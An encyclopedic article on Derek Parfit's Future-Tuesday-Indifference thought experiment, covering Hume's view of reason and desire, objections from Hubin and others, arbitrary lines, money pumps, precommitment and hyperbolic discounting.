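# Future-Tuesday-Indifference and whether basic preferences can be irrational

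## What is Future-Tuesday-Indifference, and what question was it meant to answer?

Someone with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, an imaginary pattern of concern, cares in the normal way about his own pains and pleasures, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The British philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) because he wanted an example of a preference that is irrational even though it rests on no mistake. Philosophers still dispute whether he found one. They have discussed the case in arguments about reasons for action and attitudes to time, and Nick Bostrom used it to distinguish intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense.

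Parfit's view implies that a person can be fully informed, clear-headed and efficient and still want something that is wrong in a non-moral sense. If he is mistaken, the man who doesn't care about his future Tuesdays is very odd but not irrational.

### The case and its stipulations

Parfit's man is a hedonist who cares about the quality of his future experiences. He needs an operation and chooses to have it next Tuesday, when it will be very painful, rather than next Wednesday, when it will hurt much less.

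Parfit stipulated that the man always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He therefore gives Tuesday pain no weight at all in his planning, rather than just less weight. If the Tuesday operation would cause 90 units of pain and the Wednesday one 5 (the numbers are only an illustration), he would count the 90 as 0 and choose Tuesday, whereas an ordinary hedonist would choose Wednesday.

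People do sometimes choose the worse of two pains, and they can often give a sensible explanation. Parfit built the case so that none of the usual explanations is available:

- The man knows that the operation will be much more painful on the Tuesday. A patient who had heard that the good anaesthetist works on Tuesdays would only be misinformed.
- He agrees that it will be just as much him who suffers on Tuesday. Someone who believed that a different person occupied his body on that day might think of the pain as that other person's problem.
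- He has no false beliefs about time. He does not suppose, for instance, that Tuesdays are a natural kind of day, different in their make-up from Wednesdays.
- He knows that Tuesday is part of a conventional calendar and that its name is arbitrary, a leftover from a religion he takes to be false. So he is not relying on the protection of the god whose day it once was.
- Tuesdays apart, he cares equally about every part of his future. This matters because Tuesday comes before Wednesday, and a more ordinary patient might take the earlier date to get the thing over with.
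- He has no other belief that would help to justify the indifference. Shortly before he introduced the case, Parfit listed several that could make it reasonable to pick the worse pain: that one owes it as a penance, that it will toughen one against later pains, that sticking to the choice will strengthen one's will, that greater suffering brings wisdom. The man believes nothing of the sort.

What is left, in Parfit's phrase, is "a bare fact" about him.

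### Hume's view of reason and desire

Parfit presented the case in a section on whether desires can be intrinsically irrational or rationally required. A desire is intrinsically irrational if the fault lies in the desire itself and not in a belief it depends on. The most influential argument that no desire can be irrational in this way is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

In the section of the *Treatise* called *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike. He argued that we use reasoning either to trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or to learn from experience what causes what, and that neither moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and he uses the total only to work out how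 much he must pay. The impulse comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and reasoning directs it towards their causes. Hume inferred that if reason cannot start an action, it cannot hold one back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that.

Hume's second argument bears more closely on Parfit's man. Only things that represent other things can be true or false. A belief is a kind of copy, and it is false when it doesn't match its original. A passion is "an original existence" and copies nothing, so it can't be false. Hume says that a man's anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick, or over five feet tall does.

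On Hume's view, a desire can be unreasonable only when it depends on a mistaken belief, either that its object exists or that the chosen means will achieve the end. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it is not. Even then, Hume added, it is strictly speaking the judgment that is unreasonable and not the passion. Where neither mistake is present, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the desire. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good to one's greater.

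Parfit's man fits the last of Hume's examples, because he acknowledges that the Tuesday operation is worse and still chooses it. He is also a clearer test than the person in Hume's more famous example, who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Much of our horror at that person is presumably moral, and Hume could share all of it without conceding that the preference is contrary to reason. The man who books a Tuesday operation harms only himself. He also makes neither of the two mistakes Hume describes. He has no false beliefs about what exists, and booking the Tuesday operation is an effective way to avoid the pains he cares about.

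Hume had an explanation for the feeling that reason must object to some preferences. He thought some passions are so calm that we easily mistake them for conclusions of reason, such as the love of life, kindness to children, and the general appetite for good and aversion to evil. A follower of Hume can say that Parfit's man lacks one of these calm passions about future Tuesdays, and that people who call him irrational notice this lack but mistake it for a failure of reason.

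### What kind of preference, and what kind of rationality?

Hume's claim is about basic preferences, which other writers call "intrinsic" or "final". A person holds a basic preference for its own sake, neither as a means to something else nor because of some further belief. Wanting a toothache to stop is an everyday example. Many of our other wants are derived. Parfit gave the example of someone who wants to go to a library only to meet a beautiful librarian. If the two were introduced elsewhere, he would have no desire left unfulfilled. Parfit drew much the same distinction between ultimate and instrumental aims, and remarked that being rich is an ultimate aim only for misers.

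The man prefers a Tuesday appointment because it spares him pain on a day he cares about, so that preference is derived. It follows from a basic pattern of concern, and Parfit judged that pattern.

There is a related distinction between instrumental and substantive rationality. Instrumental rationality is skill and consistency in choosing means to whatever ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes its core as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose a woman wants her toothache to stop, knows that the dentist would stop it, and has the money and time to go, but never calls. She falls short by this standard. Now suppose she wants the toothache to continue, only for its own sake, and skillfully arranges her week to keep it going. Her choice of means is faultless. Anyone who still thinks she is irrational believes in substantive rationality,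 which also depends on what one's ends are.

Many philosophers doubt that basic preferences can be irrational. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, notes the common suggestion that acting rationally is just being instrumentally rational. This position is usually called "Humean", though Hume himself seems to have gone further, since he attributed even a bad choice of means to a mistaken judgment about causes.

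Podgorski (2025) points out in *Rationality and Time Bias* that a Humean, who holds that there are no reasons for preferences, can still criticize preferences for being incoherent. For example, a Humean can find fault with someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples, because those preferences conflict with one another. But if the complaint is only that someone prefers apples to oranges for no reason, the Humean can decline to give a justification. Parfit's man is therefore a problem for the Humean only if his preferences are coherent, or if the fault in them is something other than incoherence.

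### The place of the case in Parfit's book

The case appears in Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit mainly aimed to refute what he called the Self-interest Theory. According to this theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, giving equal weight to every part of his future, and it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit thought people had taken this theory for granted for more than two thousand years.

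Its main challenger in the book is the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what he wants or values when he acts. The theory has three versions. On the Instrumental version, he has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, with stronger desires counting for more. The Deliberative version replaces his actual desires with those he would have if he knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. Neither of these two versions allows that a desire could be irrational in itself.

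On the Critical version, some desires are intrinsically irrational and provide no good reasons for acting. Others may be rationally required, so that a person who lacked them would be irrational. A set of desires may also be irrational even if no single desire in it is, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Parfit defended this version, which he called strangely neglected.

Applied to the man and his operation, the theories come apart as follows.

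| Theory | What a person has most reason to do | What follows for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest Theory | Whatever would be best for himself, all parts of his future counting equally | He should choose Wednesday |
| Present-aim Theory, Instrumental version | Whatever would best fulfil his present desires | He should choose Tuesday |
| Present-aim Theory, Deliberative version | Whatever would best achieve what he would want after ideal deliberation | He should choose Tuesday, if the indifference survives deliberation |
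| Present-aim Theory, Critical version | Whatever would best fulfil those of his present desires that are not irrational | If the indifference is irrational, it gives him no good reason to choose Tuesday |

The third row contains an "if", and a defender of the Deliberative version might reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a desire. Parfit anticipated this reply. If the claim is true by definition, the defender has to decide which desires are irrational before he can say what clear thinking is, so he has granted the objection. If it is a prediction about how people would turn out, it is hard to check, and Parfit held that a complete theory of rationality should count irrational desires as irrational even if no clear-headed person would ever have them.

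The first row shows why Parfit needed the Critical version. Under the Self-interest Theory, the man is irrational because his Tuesdays are as much a part of his future as his Wednesdays. Parfit wanted to reject that theory, but if he had replaced it with the Instrumental or the Deliberative version, he would have had no grounds for criticising a man who knowingly arranges agony for himself. The Critical version let him reject the Self-interest Theory and still call the man irrational.

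### What Parfit meant by "irrational"

"Irrational" is ordinarily a severe criticism. Parfit compared it to "wicked", which marks the far end of a range of moral criticisms, and said he would stretch it to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. A wholly irrational desire directly provides no reason for acting, and a partly irrational one provides a weaker reason than it otherwise would. Parfit included "directly" to allow for cases like claustrophobia. A claustrophobic who knows that he is safe in a small room may have an irrational desire to get out, but his intense dislike of being there gives him a reason to leave.

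Under the stretched definition of "irrational", one can agree with Parfit without thinking the man mad. The disagreement is also no longer about the word. Some followers of Hume refuse to call any desire irrational, but Parfit thought this refusal would be trivial if they agreed that some desires provide no good reason for acting. By a reason he meant a good reason, not just an explanation of what somebody did. The man's indifference fully explains his choice, but Parfit denied that it justifies the choice, since he thought a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

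### Two versions of the man

Parfit also stipulated that throughout every Tuesday, the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. On Monday evening, he is completely calm about the next day's operation. Once the surgeon starts on Tuesday, he minds the pain as much as anyone would, but he still doesn't care about what will happen to him the following Tuesday. This is the Switching version, which is the one Parfit described. Parfit did not say how the man feels on Wednesday about the agony of the day before.

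Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), reports that the philosopher Sharon Street distinguished two versions of the case. In the first, the man works against himself, arranging before Tuesday to suffer that day and then trying on Tuesday to undo the arrangement. In the second, the Constant version, he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays at all times, including while he feels it. This removes the conflict but raises a doubt about whether a pain that leaves him unmoved while he has it is as bad as the pain of the same injury on a Wednesday.

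Podgorski divides the case differently. Parfit's man treats one day of the week differently from the rest, and he also treats the future differently from the present. Either asymmetry might be what strikes us as irrational. To isolate the first, Podgorski invents Garfield, who strongly prefers pain on any other day to an equal pain on a Monday, whether that Monday is past, present or future. Garfield would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on a Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a forgotten childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. He minds Monday pains more than others, whereas the man in the Constant version does not mind Tuesday pains at all. But neither man's preferences change at midnight, so an objection that depends on such a change can succeed against Parfit's original man without applying to either of them.

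## Why did Parfit call this pattern of concern irrational?

Parfit's own objection was to how the man ranks two pains beforehand, and it does not depend on the change that comes over him at midnight. To make this objection, Parfit had to explain how a desire that involves no mistake could still be open to rational criticism.

Hume argued that desires can't conflict with reason because they can't be true or false. Parfit replied that we have reasons for acting as well as for believing, so there is practical as well as theoretical rationality. On this view, a desire can be irrational without depending on a bad belief, simply because it gives the person who has it no reason to act.

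Donald Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991) defended a modified form of Hume's view against Parfit, but conceded that Hume's argument for it fails because something can conflict with reason without being true or false. Hubin imagined a gambler who cares only about his winnings and knows that each result is independent of the last, yet bets in a way that would make sense only if the results were connected. The gambler's betting is irrational, though none of his beliefs is. Hubin still thought that practical criticism is always about how well we serve our ends. Parfit needed a criticism of the ends themselves, because the man who books a Tuesday operation serves the ends he has at the time perfectly well.

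### What makes something worth desiring

Parfit began with ordinary reasons. If I help someone, my reason is usually that he needed help or that I had promised it, rather than that I wanted to. My reason for reading a book may be that it is witty, or that it explains why the Universe exists. In each case the reason is a feature of the thing I want, and Parfit called things with such features "worth desiring".

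Parfit accepted that our desires can affect our reasons. If a book explains the causes of the First World War, that gives me a reason to read it only if I want to know them. But if reasons come from the features of what people want, we can ask of any desire whether its object has a feature that gives us a reason to want it. Parfit held that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something that is worth avoiding.

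Parfit set real masochists aside as too complicated and imagined a person who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time. This person knows that he won't enjoy the pain at all, that it won't relieve any guilt or benefit him in any other way, and that while it lasts he will very strongly want it to stop. Parfit thought most of us would call that desire irrational.

### The argument in steps

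The man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference does not want pain. He only prefers one pain to another, so Parfit's argument has to be about a comparison. It can be set out like this:

1. What justifies a desire or preference is usually some feature of its object that makes the object worth desiring.
2. The agony on Tuesday would be worse than the mild pain on Wednesday, and the man knows this.
3. The only thing that favours the agony, in his eyes, is that it would be on a Tuesday.
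4. That a pain would be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
5. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.
6. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
7. So his preference is irrational.

Parfit stipulated that steps 2 and 3 are true, so the disagreement is about steps 4 and 6. Both are claims about reasons, and Parfit asserted them without deriving them from anything more basic. His comment on the man's appeal to the date is just "This is no reason."

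Step 6 is more plausible than a general ban on preferring things for no reason. Suppose a shopper reaches for the left-hand one of two identical tins of soup. She has no reason to prefer it, but nobody would criticise her, because she has no reason against preferring it either. The man's preference is different. Parfit (1995) said explicitly in an interview that the greater severity of the Tuesday agony counts against preferring it. The man therefore has a strong reason against his preference and, if step 4 is true, no reason for it.

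### Desires that Parfit did not criticise

Parfit defended many strange desires, so he did not consider a desire irrational just because he found it strange.

Parfit said that the desires involved in purely physical pains and pleasures cannot be irrational. He loved cold showers and other people hate them, and neither reaction is a mistake. Wanting to eat something because of its taste is not irrational, even if the taste disgusts everyone else. Many people strongly want not to hear squeaking chalk, although they don't mind other squeaks of very similar pitch and timbre. Parfit called this desire odd but not irrational.

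He didn't explain this exemption at length, but the reason is probably that such likes and dislikes help make the experiences pleasant or unpleasant. The cold water is neither good nor bad for the bather apart from his liking or disliking it, so his dislike cannot be mistaken about its value. Podgorski makes a similar point about ice cream. Rationality may not require a preference between chocolate and vanilla, but someone who prefers chocolate usually does so because she likes the taste more, which is a good reason.

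Whims are exempt too, if their objects have some appeal. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some into the next rocket, just because he likes the idea. Parfit called this an excellent whim and thought parsley in the sea would be a poor one. He was joking, but if one whim can be better than another, something about its object must make it better.

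Parfit applied the same test to more disturbing desires. Some people who have no wish to die feel an urge to jump when they stand at the edge of a precipice. Some of them want to soar through the air, which Parfit thought worth desiring, since "we can rationally envy birds." Others want only to jump, and he thought that this might be irrational. He also discussed a report that certain Japanese couples leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy. He suggested that they want their lives to end at the best point, before the ecstasy decays, which he found unusual but not clearly irrational. It would make no sense, however, for them to want to die because death would end their ecstasy.

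The patient who chooses the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen himself, passes the test as well. He prefers the worse pain because he thinks that he deserves it or that it will help him endure later pains. Hume's followers can agree about this patient, because his preference depends on one of these beliefs and so isn't basic.

### Preferences between pains

Parfit thought the clearest cases of irrationality were among our "second-order" desires about possible pains and pleasures. Philosophers more often use this term for desires about one's own desires, but here it means preferring, in advance, one painful experience to another, as distinct from disliking a sensation while one has it.

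The difference matters because a dislike helps determine how bad an experience is, whereas a preference between two experiences comes after the dislike has had that effect. Suppose one patient finds drilling worse than injections and another finds the opposite. Neither is irrational. But if the first patient has to undergo one of the two, and chooses drilling while agreeing that it will be worse for him, we can reasonably ask what reason he has, since his own dislikes already make drilling the worse option.

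The Switching version fits this account well because the man's reaction on Tuesday leaves no doubt that the pain is bad for him. In the Constant version he has no such reaction, so a defender could try to group him with the people who love cold showers.

Hubin objected that Parfit had changed the subject from whether a desire can be irrational in itself to whether "patterns of concern" can be, and these seem to be sets of desires with different strengths. Hubin pointed out that even if some patterns are irrational, this supports only part of the Critical Present-aim Theory, which also allows single desires to be irrational. The objection is partly fair. Parfit did offer the desire for pointless future pain as a single irrational desire, but his favourite examples, including the man who ignores Tuesdays and the two men Parfit invented to accompany him, all involve caring about one thing and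 not about another much like it.

### A year and a mile

The first of them has a "bias towards the next year". He cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that. He has no false beliefs either, and he knows that later pains will be just as painful and just as much his. Parfit contrasted him with people who have the very common near bias, who care less about pains the further off they are.

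He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months. The two weeks fall within the year and count in full, for a weight of 2. The three weeks fall outside it and count for half, for a weight of 1.5. The table compares him with someone who has no bias about time and with someone whose concern falls gradually, halving with each year of delay, a rate chosen only for illustration.

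| Pattern of concern | 2 weeks of pain in 11 months | 3 weeks of pain in 13 months | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concern for all times | 2 | 3 | The 2 weeks |
| Bias towards the next year | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | The 3 weeks |
| Concern that halves gradually over each year | 2 × 0.53 = about 1.1 | 3 × 0.47 = about 1.4 | The 2 weeks |

The person with the gradual bias also cares less about the future, but he doesn't accept an extra week of pain in exchange for a two-month delay. Moving a pain from 52 weeks away to 53 reduces its weight by little more than one per cent for him, but halves it for the man with the bias towards the next year. Parfit asked how one week could be a reason for halving it. The man can answer only that the later pain is more than a year away. This resembles saying that the pain is further in the future, which Parfit thought might perhaps be a defensible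 reason for caring less, but he found the man's answer much harder to defend.

The second man has what Parfit called Within-a-Mile-Altruism. He cares greatly about the well-being of everyone less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously to the relief fund if a flood strikes people within the mile, but nothing if it strikes people a mile and a quarter away. Parfit specified that the man really does care less about the more distant victims, and is not following a policy for keeping his charity within limits.

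The Within-a-Mile Altruist's pattern of concern also resembles a common attitude. Many people care more about their neighbours or their own community, and Parfit said that few would call this irrational. He didn't think it irrational to care equally about everyone either, and he allowed that someone who cares about nobody else may not be irrational, though deplorable. The Within-a-Mile Altruist is surely better than such a person, since he helps at least some people. Yet Parfit judged him irrational because he treats two suffering strangers so differently when one is just inside the mile and the other just outside it.

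This complaint differs slightly from the one in the seven steps above. The Within-a-Mile Altruist need not prefer a worse outcome to a better one, because the strangers may be suffering equally. His fault is that he doesn't care about them equally. Parfit stated the general principle in these terms, saying that second-order desires are irrational if they discriminate arbitrarily between equally bad pains or equally good pleasures. The blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) likewise traces the fault in both the Tuesday and mile cases to a failure to treat like cases alike.

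Parfit's two complaints have different remedies. If the only trouble is unequal treatment, the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could fix this by ceasing to care about pain on any future day. Chappell argues in *Parfit's Ethics* that this would merely make him more consistently irrational, because he would still be failing to respond to how bad agony is. A follower of Hume who dislikes arbitrary distinctions could accept a rule against unequal treatment, since it rules out only combinations of desires, but could not accept that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it. Parfit argued for that claim directly in later work. In 1984 he used both complaints without separating them, and only the complaint about preferring the worse pain for no reason clearly conflicts with Hume.

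### Is a position or a line enough?

Parfit said that each man in his imaginary cases cares less about some suffering because of a property that is "purely positional" and that draws an arbitrary line. A positional property concerns only where or when something happens. We can't judge what a pain will be like by whether it will be on a Tuesday or more than a year away, or how much a stranger is suffering by how far he is from someone's house.

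A positional property doesn't seem to be enough to make a pattern of concern irrational, and Parfit did not claim in this part of the book that it was. He left open there whether the gradual version of near bias, which depends only on position, is rational. Podgorski adds that we often care about pains because of features unrelated to how they feel. For example, we care more about a pain if it is our own or our child's than if it is a stranger's. If a pain's own qualities were the only rational basis for concern, this would be irrational too.

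Parfit saw this difficulty himself. Later in the book, he considered the argument that when a pain is felt makes no difference to its quality, since a pain is no less painful for being further off. He called this an excellent argument and the best objection to near bias. But he pointed out that a defender of the Self-interest Theory can't use it, because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. Anyone who uses it against the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has to decide whether they are willing to give up their special concern for themselves.

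The charge of irrationality must therefore rest mainly on the arbitrary line, and it may hold even when the line doesn't involve a positional property. Imagine someone who cares normally about any pain that lasts ten minutes or more, but not at all about one that lasts a second less than ten minutes. Duration is not a positional property, since a longer pain contains more pain. But his attitude looks as open to criticism as the bias towards the next year, because one extra second can't justify so large a difference in concern.

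It is harder to say what makes a line arbitrary. Sharpness alone can't explain it. If the man's concern declined gradually from Sunday, reached nothing on Tuesday and recovered by Thursday, nobody would think him more reasonable. Sharp lines can also be sensible, as when a charity helps only one town because it can't afford to help everywhere. Parfit implied as much when he specified that the Within-a-Mile Altruist was not following a policy. So a line seems to be arbitrary when there is no good reason to draw it there. Podgorski understands arbitrary differences in much the same way, as differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. But then calling the line around Tuesday arbitrary just repeats step 4 of the argument and gives it no independent support.

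Parfit thought that even a narrow principle against arbitrary lines would have wide implications. In a note, he cited the historian of ethics J. B. Schneewind, who observed that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's "self-evident axioms" all remove arbitrary limits on the scope or force of reasons.

### Is the case too bizarre to judge?

Parfit himself raised the objection that our reactions to Future-Tuesday-Indifference may be worthless, because it is so peculiar and, so far as anyone knows, nobody has ever had it. He answered by introducing two other men, whose attitudes are also imaginary but are cruder versions of attitudes that many people have.

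This answer works better for the other two men than for the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, whom it is supposed to help. The bias towards the next year is a cruder form of near bias, and Within-a-Mile-Altruism is a cruder form of local loyalty, but indifference to Tuesdays is not a cruder form of any familiar attitude. People who dread Mondays dread what happens on them. Still, if we can judge a man who halves his concern at 53 weeks, it is hard to see why we couldn't judge one who draws the line around a day of the week.

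Parfit could also say that imaginary cases are a fair test of the theory he was attacking. Hume's followers claim that no possible desire is irrational if it involves no mistake, so a single possible exception would refute them. Hume himself used an imaginary case when he mentioned someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

More worryingly, we may call the man irrational only because we can't understand him. Hubin discussed a woman named Scarlet, adapted from an example by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wants a saucer of mud with her at all times, for no further reason. If Scarlet told us that the mud reminded her of her family's land, we would sympathise. Without a story like that we are baffled, but Hubin argued that our bafflement is about Scarlet and how she came to want this. It doesn't follow that she has no reason to pick up the saucer.

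Parfit can't have been treating strangeness as the test of irrationality, because he defended people who can't bear chalk and lovers who jump off cliffs. The man who ignores Tuesdays also differs from Scarlet in an important way, because he knows there is something wrong with agony, whereas nothing need be wrong with a saucer of mud.

### Does "this is no reason" beg the question?

A follower of Hume will not consider the man irrational just because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He thinks no basic preference is based on a reason, so the man's preferences are no different from anyone else's in this respect.

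Hubin developed this reply in detail, pointing out that a fact is arbitrary only from some standpoint. Whether a pain is mine or yours is arbitrary from the moral standpoint but not from the standpoint of prudence. Similarly, a follower of Hume can agree that the date of a pain is arbitrary from the standpoint of prudence, but it is not arbitrary from the standpoint of the man's own concerns. Hubin argued that Parfit would have to identify a standpoint that rationality requires everyone to take in order to show that the man is irrational, and that Parfit had not done so. Even if the date were arbitrary from every standpoint but the man's own, rationality might still not require anyone to take those other standpoints.

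Hubin also thought it unfair to demand a reason from the man. If the man could give one, such as a belief that Tuesdays are special, his indifference would depend on that belief and would no longer be basic. Our own aversion to pain is just as basic. We can explain what causes it, since almost all human beings share the relevant physiology, but Hubin denied that we can give a reason for it. He regarded Parfit's principle about what is "worth desiring" as a bald assertion. He accepted that things can be desirable by moral, aesthetic or prudential standards, but he objected that we can easily construct a standard that any given set of desires fails to meet, so someone has to show which standard is authoritative.

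Parfit's best reply is that Hubin has confused two ways of having a reason for a desire. One is to derive it from another desire, and basic desires by definition have no reasons of that sort. But on Parfit's account, a reason is normally a feature of the thing desired. If someone asks why I want to avoid agony, I can answer that it is agony. This seems a perfectly good answer, because it points to what agony is like, even though it doesn't derive my aversion from a further aim. The man accepts this answer for agony on the other six days of the week, but he can't point to any comparable feature of Tuesday to explain his indifference.

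Hubin would probably reply that this only describes what most of us happen to care about. The man cares how pains feel when they are not on future Tuesdays, and nothing in the feeling itself can show him that he must care about it more widely. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept. Parfit assumes that some features of pain are reasons for everyone, and Hume's followers assume that nothing is a reason for a basic desire. Those who, like Hubin, think Hume's argument about truth and falsity fails can't use it to support that assumption. Hubin said that he was not relying on the burden of proof. He found the Humean view initially plausible, and he thought its critics had to produce a theory on which basic desires could be irrational.

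The case can still have some force even if it proves nothing to a determined Humean. Podgorski observes that someone who is confident that preferences need no reasons may conclude that the man is not irrational, while someone who finds his irrationality obvious may conclude that a theory that can't account for it is false. Podgorski says Parfit drew the second conclusion. How obvious the man's irrationality is depends partly on what we mean by "irrational". Hubin accepted that desires can be crazy, but he thought that a crazy desire still gives the person who has it a reason to act, if it is basic and can be satisfied.

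## Is the man inconsistent, and can he be exploited?

If the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference is inconsistent, Hume's followers can call him irrational without agreeing with Parfit that everyone has a reason to avoid agony. The inconsistency could be among the preferences he has on a single day, or between those he has on different days.

### His preferences on a single day

Suppose that on day *t* he is comparing several prospects, each with some amount of pain on each day *d*. He multiplies each day's pain by a weight, adds up the results, and puts a minus sign in front because pain is bad:

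Value of a prospect on day *t* = −(sum over all days *d* of *w*(*t*, *d*) × pain on day *d*)

The weight *w*(*t*, *d*) is 0 if *d* is a Tuesday later than *t*, and 1 otherwise. On Sunday, 10 units of pain on Tuesday count as 0, while 2 units on Wednesday count as −2. Once Tuesday comes, that day's pain has its full weight, but pain on the following Tuesday still has none. The formula also gives full weight to pains on past Tuesdays, but this doesn't affect his choices because he can't change the past.

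On any one day, the man assigns each prospect a single number and prefers prospects with higher numbers. His preferences are therefore complete, meaning that for any two prospects he either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are also transitive, so if he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, he prefers X to Z.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk, has two further axioms, which are about gambles:

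- Independence: if he prefers X to Y, he also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

He satisfies both if he values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of causing 90 units of pain on Tuesday and a 50% chance of causing 4 units on Wednesday. On Sunday he values it at half of 0 plus half of −4, which is −2. He would choose it over a guaranteed 3 units of pain on Thursday, but not over a guaranteed 1 unit. This way of choosing is strange, but it obeys all four axioms.

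Continuity would fail if he used Tuesday pain as a tie-breaker, preferring less of it only when everything else was equal. He would then prefer no pain to agony on Tuesday, and agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday. He would even choose certain agony on Tuesday over a one-in-a-billion chance of mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit avoided this by stipulating that the man doesn't care about future Tuesdays at all.

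The man calculates expected utility correctly, given his preferences. The philosopher Craig Callender explains in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that in modern utility theory, one outcome is more valuable to you than another if you prefer it, whether or not it gives you more pleasure. On Sunday the man's utility for Tuesday pain is 0, so he is right to count it as 0. Some people say that he leaves Tuesdays out of the sum and gets the wrong total. That would be a fair criticism of someone who wanted to minimize his total pain and forgot about a day, but the man has no such aim. We can say that he ought to care about Tuesday pain, but then we are criticizing his preferences rather than his arithmetic.

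### From Sunday to Tuesday

In the Switching version, where he cares about his pain once Tuesday comes, his ranking changes during the week. Suppose an operation will cause him 10 units of pain if he has it on Tuesday or 2 if he has it on Wednesday. He has booked Wednesday, the clinic charges $1 to change an appointment, and he would gladly pay $1 to avoid 2 units of pain.

| Day | Value of Tuesday operation | Value of Wednesday operation | What he does |
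|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0 | −2 | Pays $1 to move to Tuesday |
| Tuesday morning | −10 | −2 | Pays $1 to move back to Wednesday |

He now has his original appointment and is $2 poorer. He prefers each trade when he makes it, but on both days he would rather have the Wednesday operation and the $2 than the Wednesday operation alone. He is therefore exploitable, because trades that he prefers one by one leave him worse off by his own standards. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

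The clinic could make more money by selling postponements. On Tuesday morning he values an operation on the following Tuesday at 0 and one on Wednesday at −2, so he pays $1 to delay it by a week, and does the same the next Tuesday. If the clinic stops selling delays after ten, he pays to have the operation the next day, a Wednesday. He has then spent $12 to have the same mild operation ten weeks late.

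The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described an ordinary version of this, which he called the "mañana effect". We want to do some unpleasant task in the future, but each day we put it off until tomorrow.

### Foresight and binding oneself

The man loses his $2 only because he doesn't think on Sunday about what he will want on Tuesday. Parfit said that the man has no false beliefs, so we can suppose he knows he will change his mind. Strotz described two strategies for people who expect to abandon their own plans.

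One is "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan that you will actually carry out. On Sunday, the man realizes that if he pays for a Tuesday appointment, he will pay again on Tuesday to get out of it. The trade would cost him $2 and gain him nothing, so he refuses it. He has the mild operation on Wednesday and loses no money.

The other strategy is "precommitment", which means removing your later options or arranging a penalty for using them. Suppose that for $1 the clinic will book him in for Tuesday and hold a deposit that he loses if he cancels. If losing the deposit would be worse for him than 8 extra units of pain, he won't cancel. This seems a good deal to him on Sunday, when he values the Tuesday operation at 0 and the Wednesday one at −2. So he pays the dollar and suffers 10 units of pain on Tuesday instead of 2 on Wednesday.

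Strotz thought that people with this sort of conflict always prefer to precommit when they are certain about the future. So the man's foresight protects him from the clinic's trades, but when he can also bind himself, it leads him to choose the worse operation. On Tuesday he will badly want to cancel, and the deposit will stop him. Chappell suggests in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that it is almost as though a new agent took over his body every Tuesday. The earlier man may then be doing something morally wrong by arranging for the later one to suffer against his will. But that would be a moral objection, whereas Parfit charged the man with irrationality.

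### How ordinary people change their minds

Many ordinary people seem to reverse their preferences as a date approaches. Economists say that people with near bias discount the future. Someone who discounts exponentially reduces the weight of a benefit or harm by the same proportion for each unit of delay, such as half every month. Someone who discounts hyperbolically reduces it steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. A simple hyperbolic rule divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in months.

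Suppose two people can each choose between a reward worth 60 on 1 May and one worth 100 on 1 June.

| Pattern of discounting | Values on 1 March | Values on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, halving every month | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 and 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 | 60 and 100 ÷ 2 = 50 |
| Hyperbolic | 60 ÷ 3 = 20 and 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | 60 and 100 ÷ 2 = 50 |

The exponential discounter prefers the smaller reward on both dates. The hyperbolic discounter plans in March to wait for the larger one, but takes the smaller one in May. Parfit gave a more everyday example in *Rationality and Time* (1984). He decides that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg in one go, but when the time comes he eases it off hair by hair.

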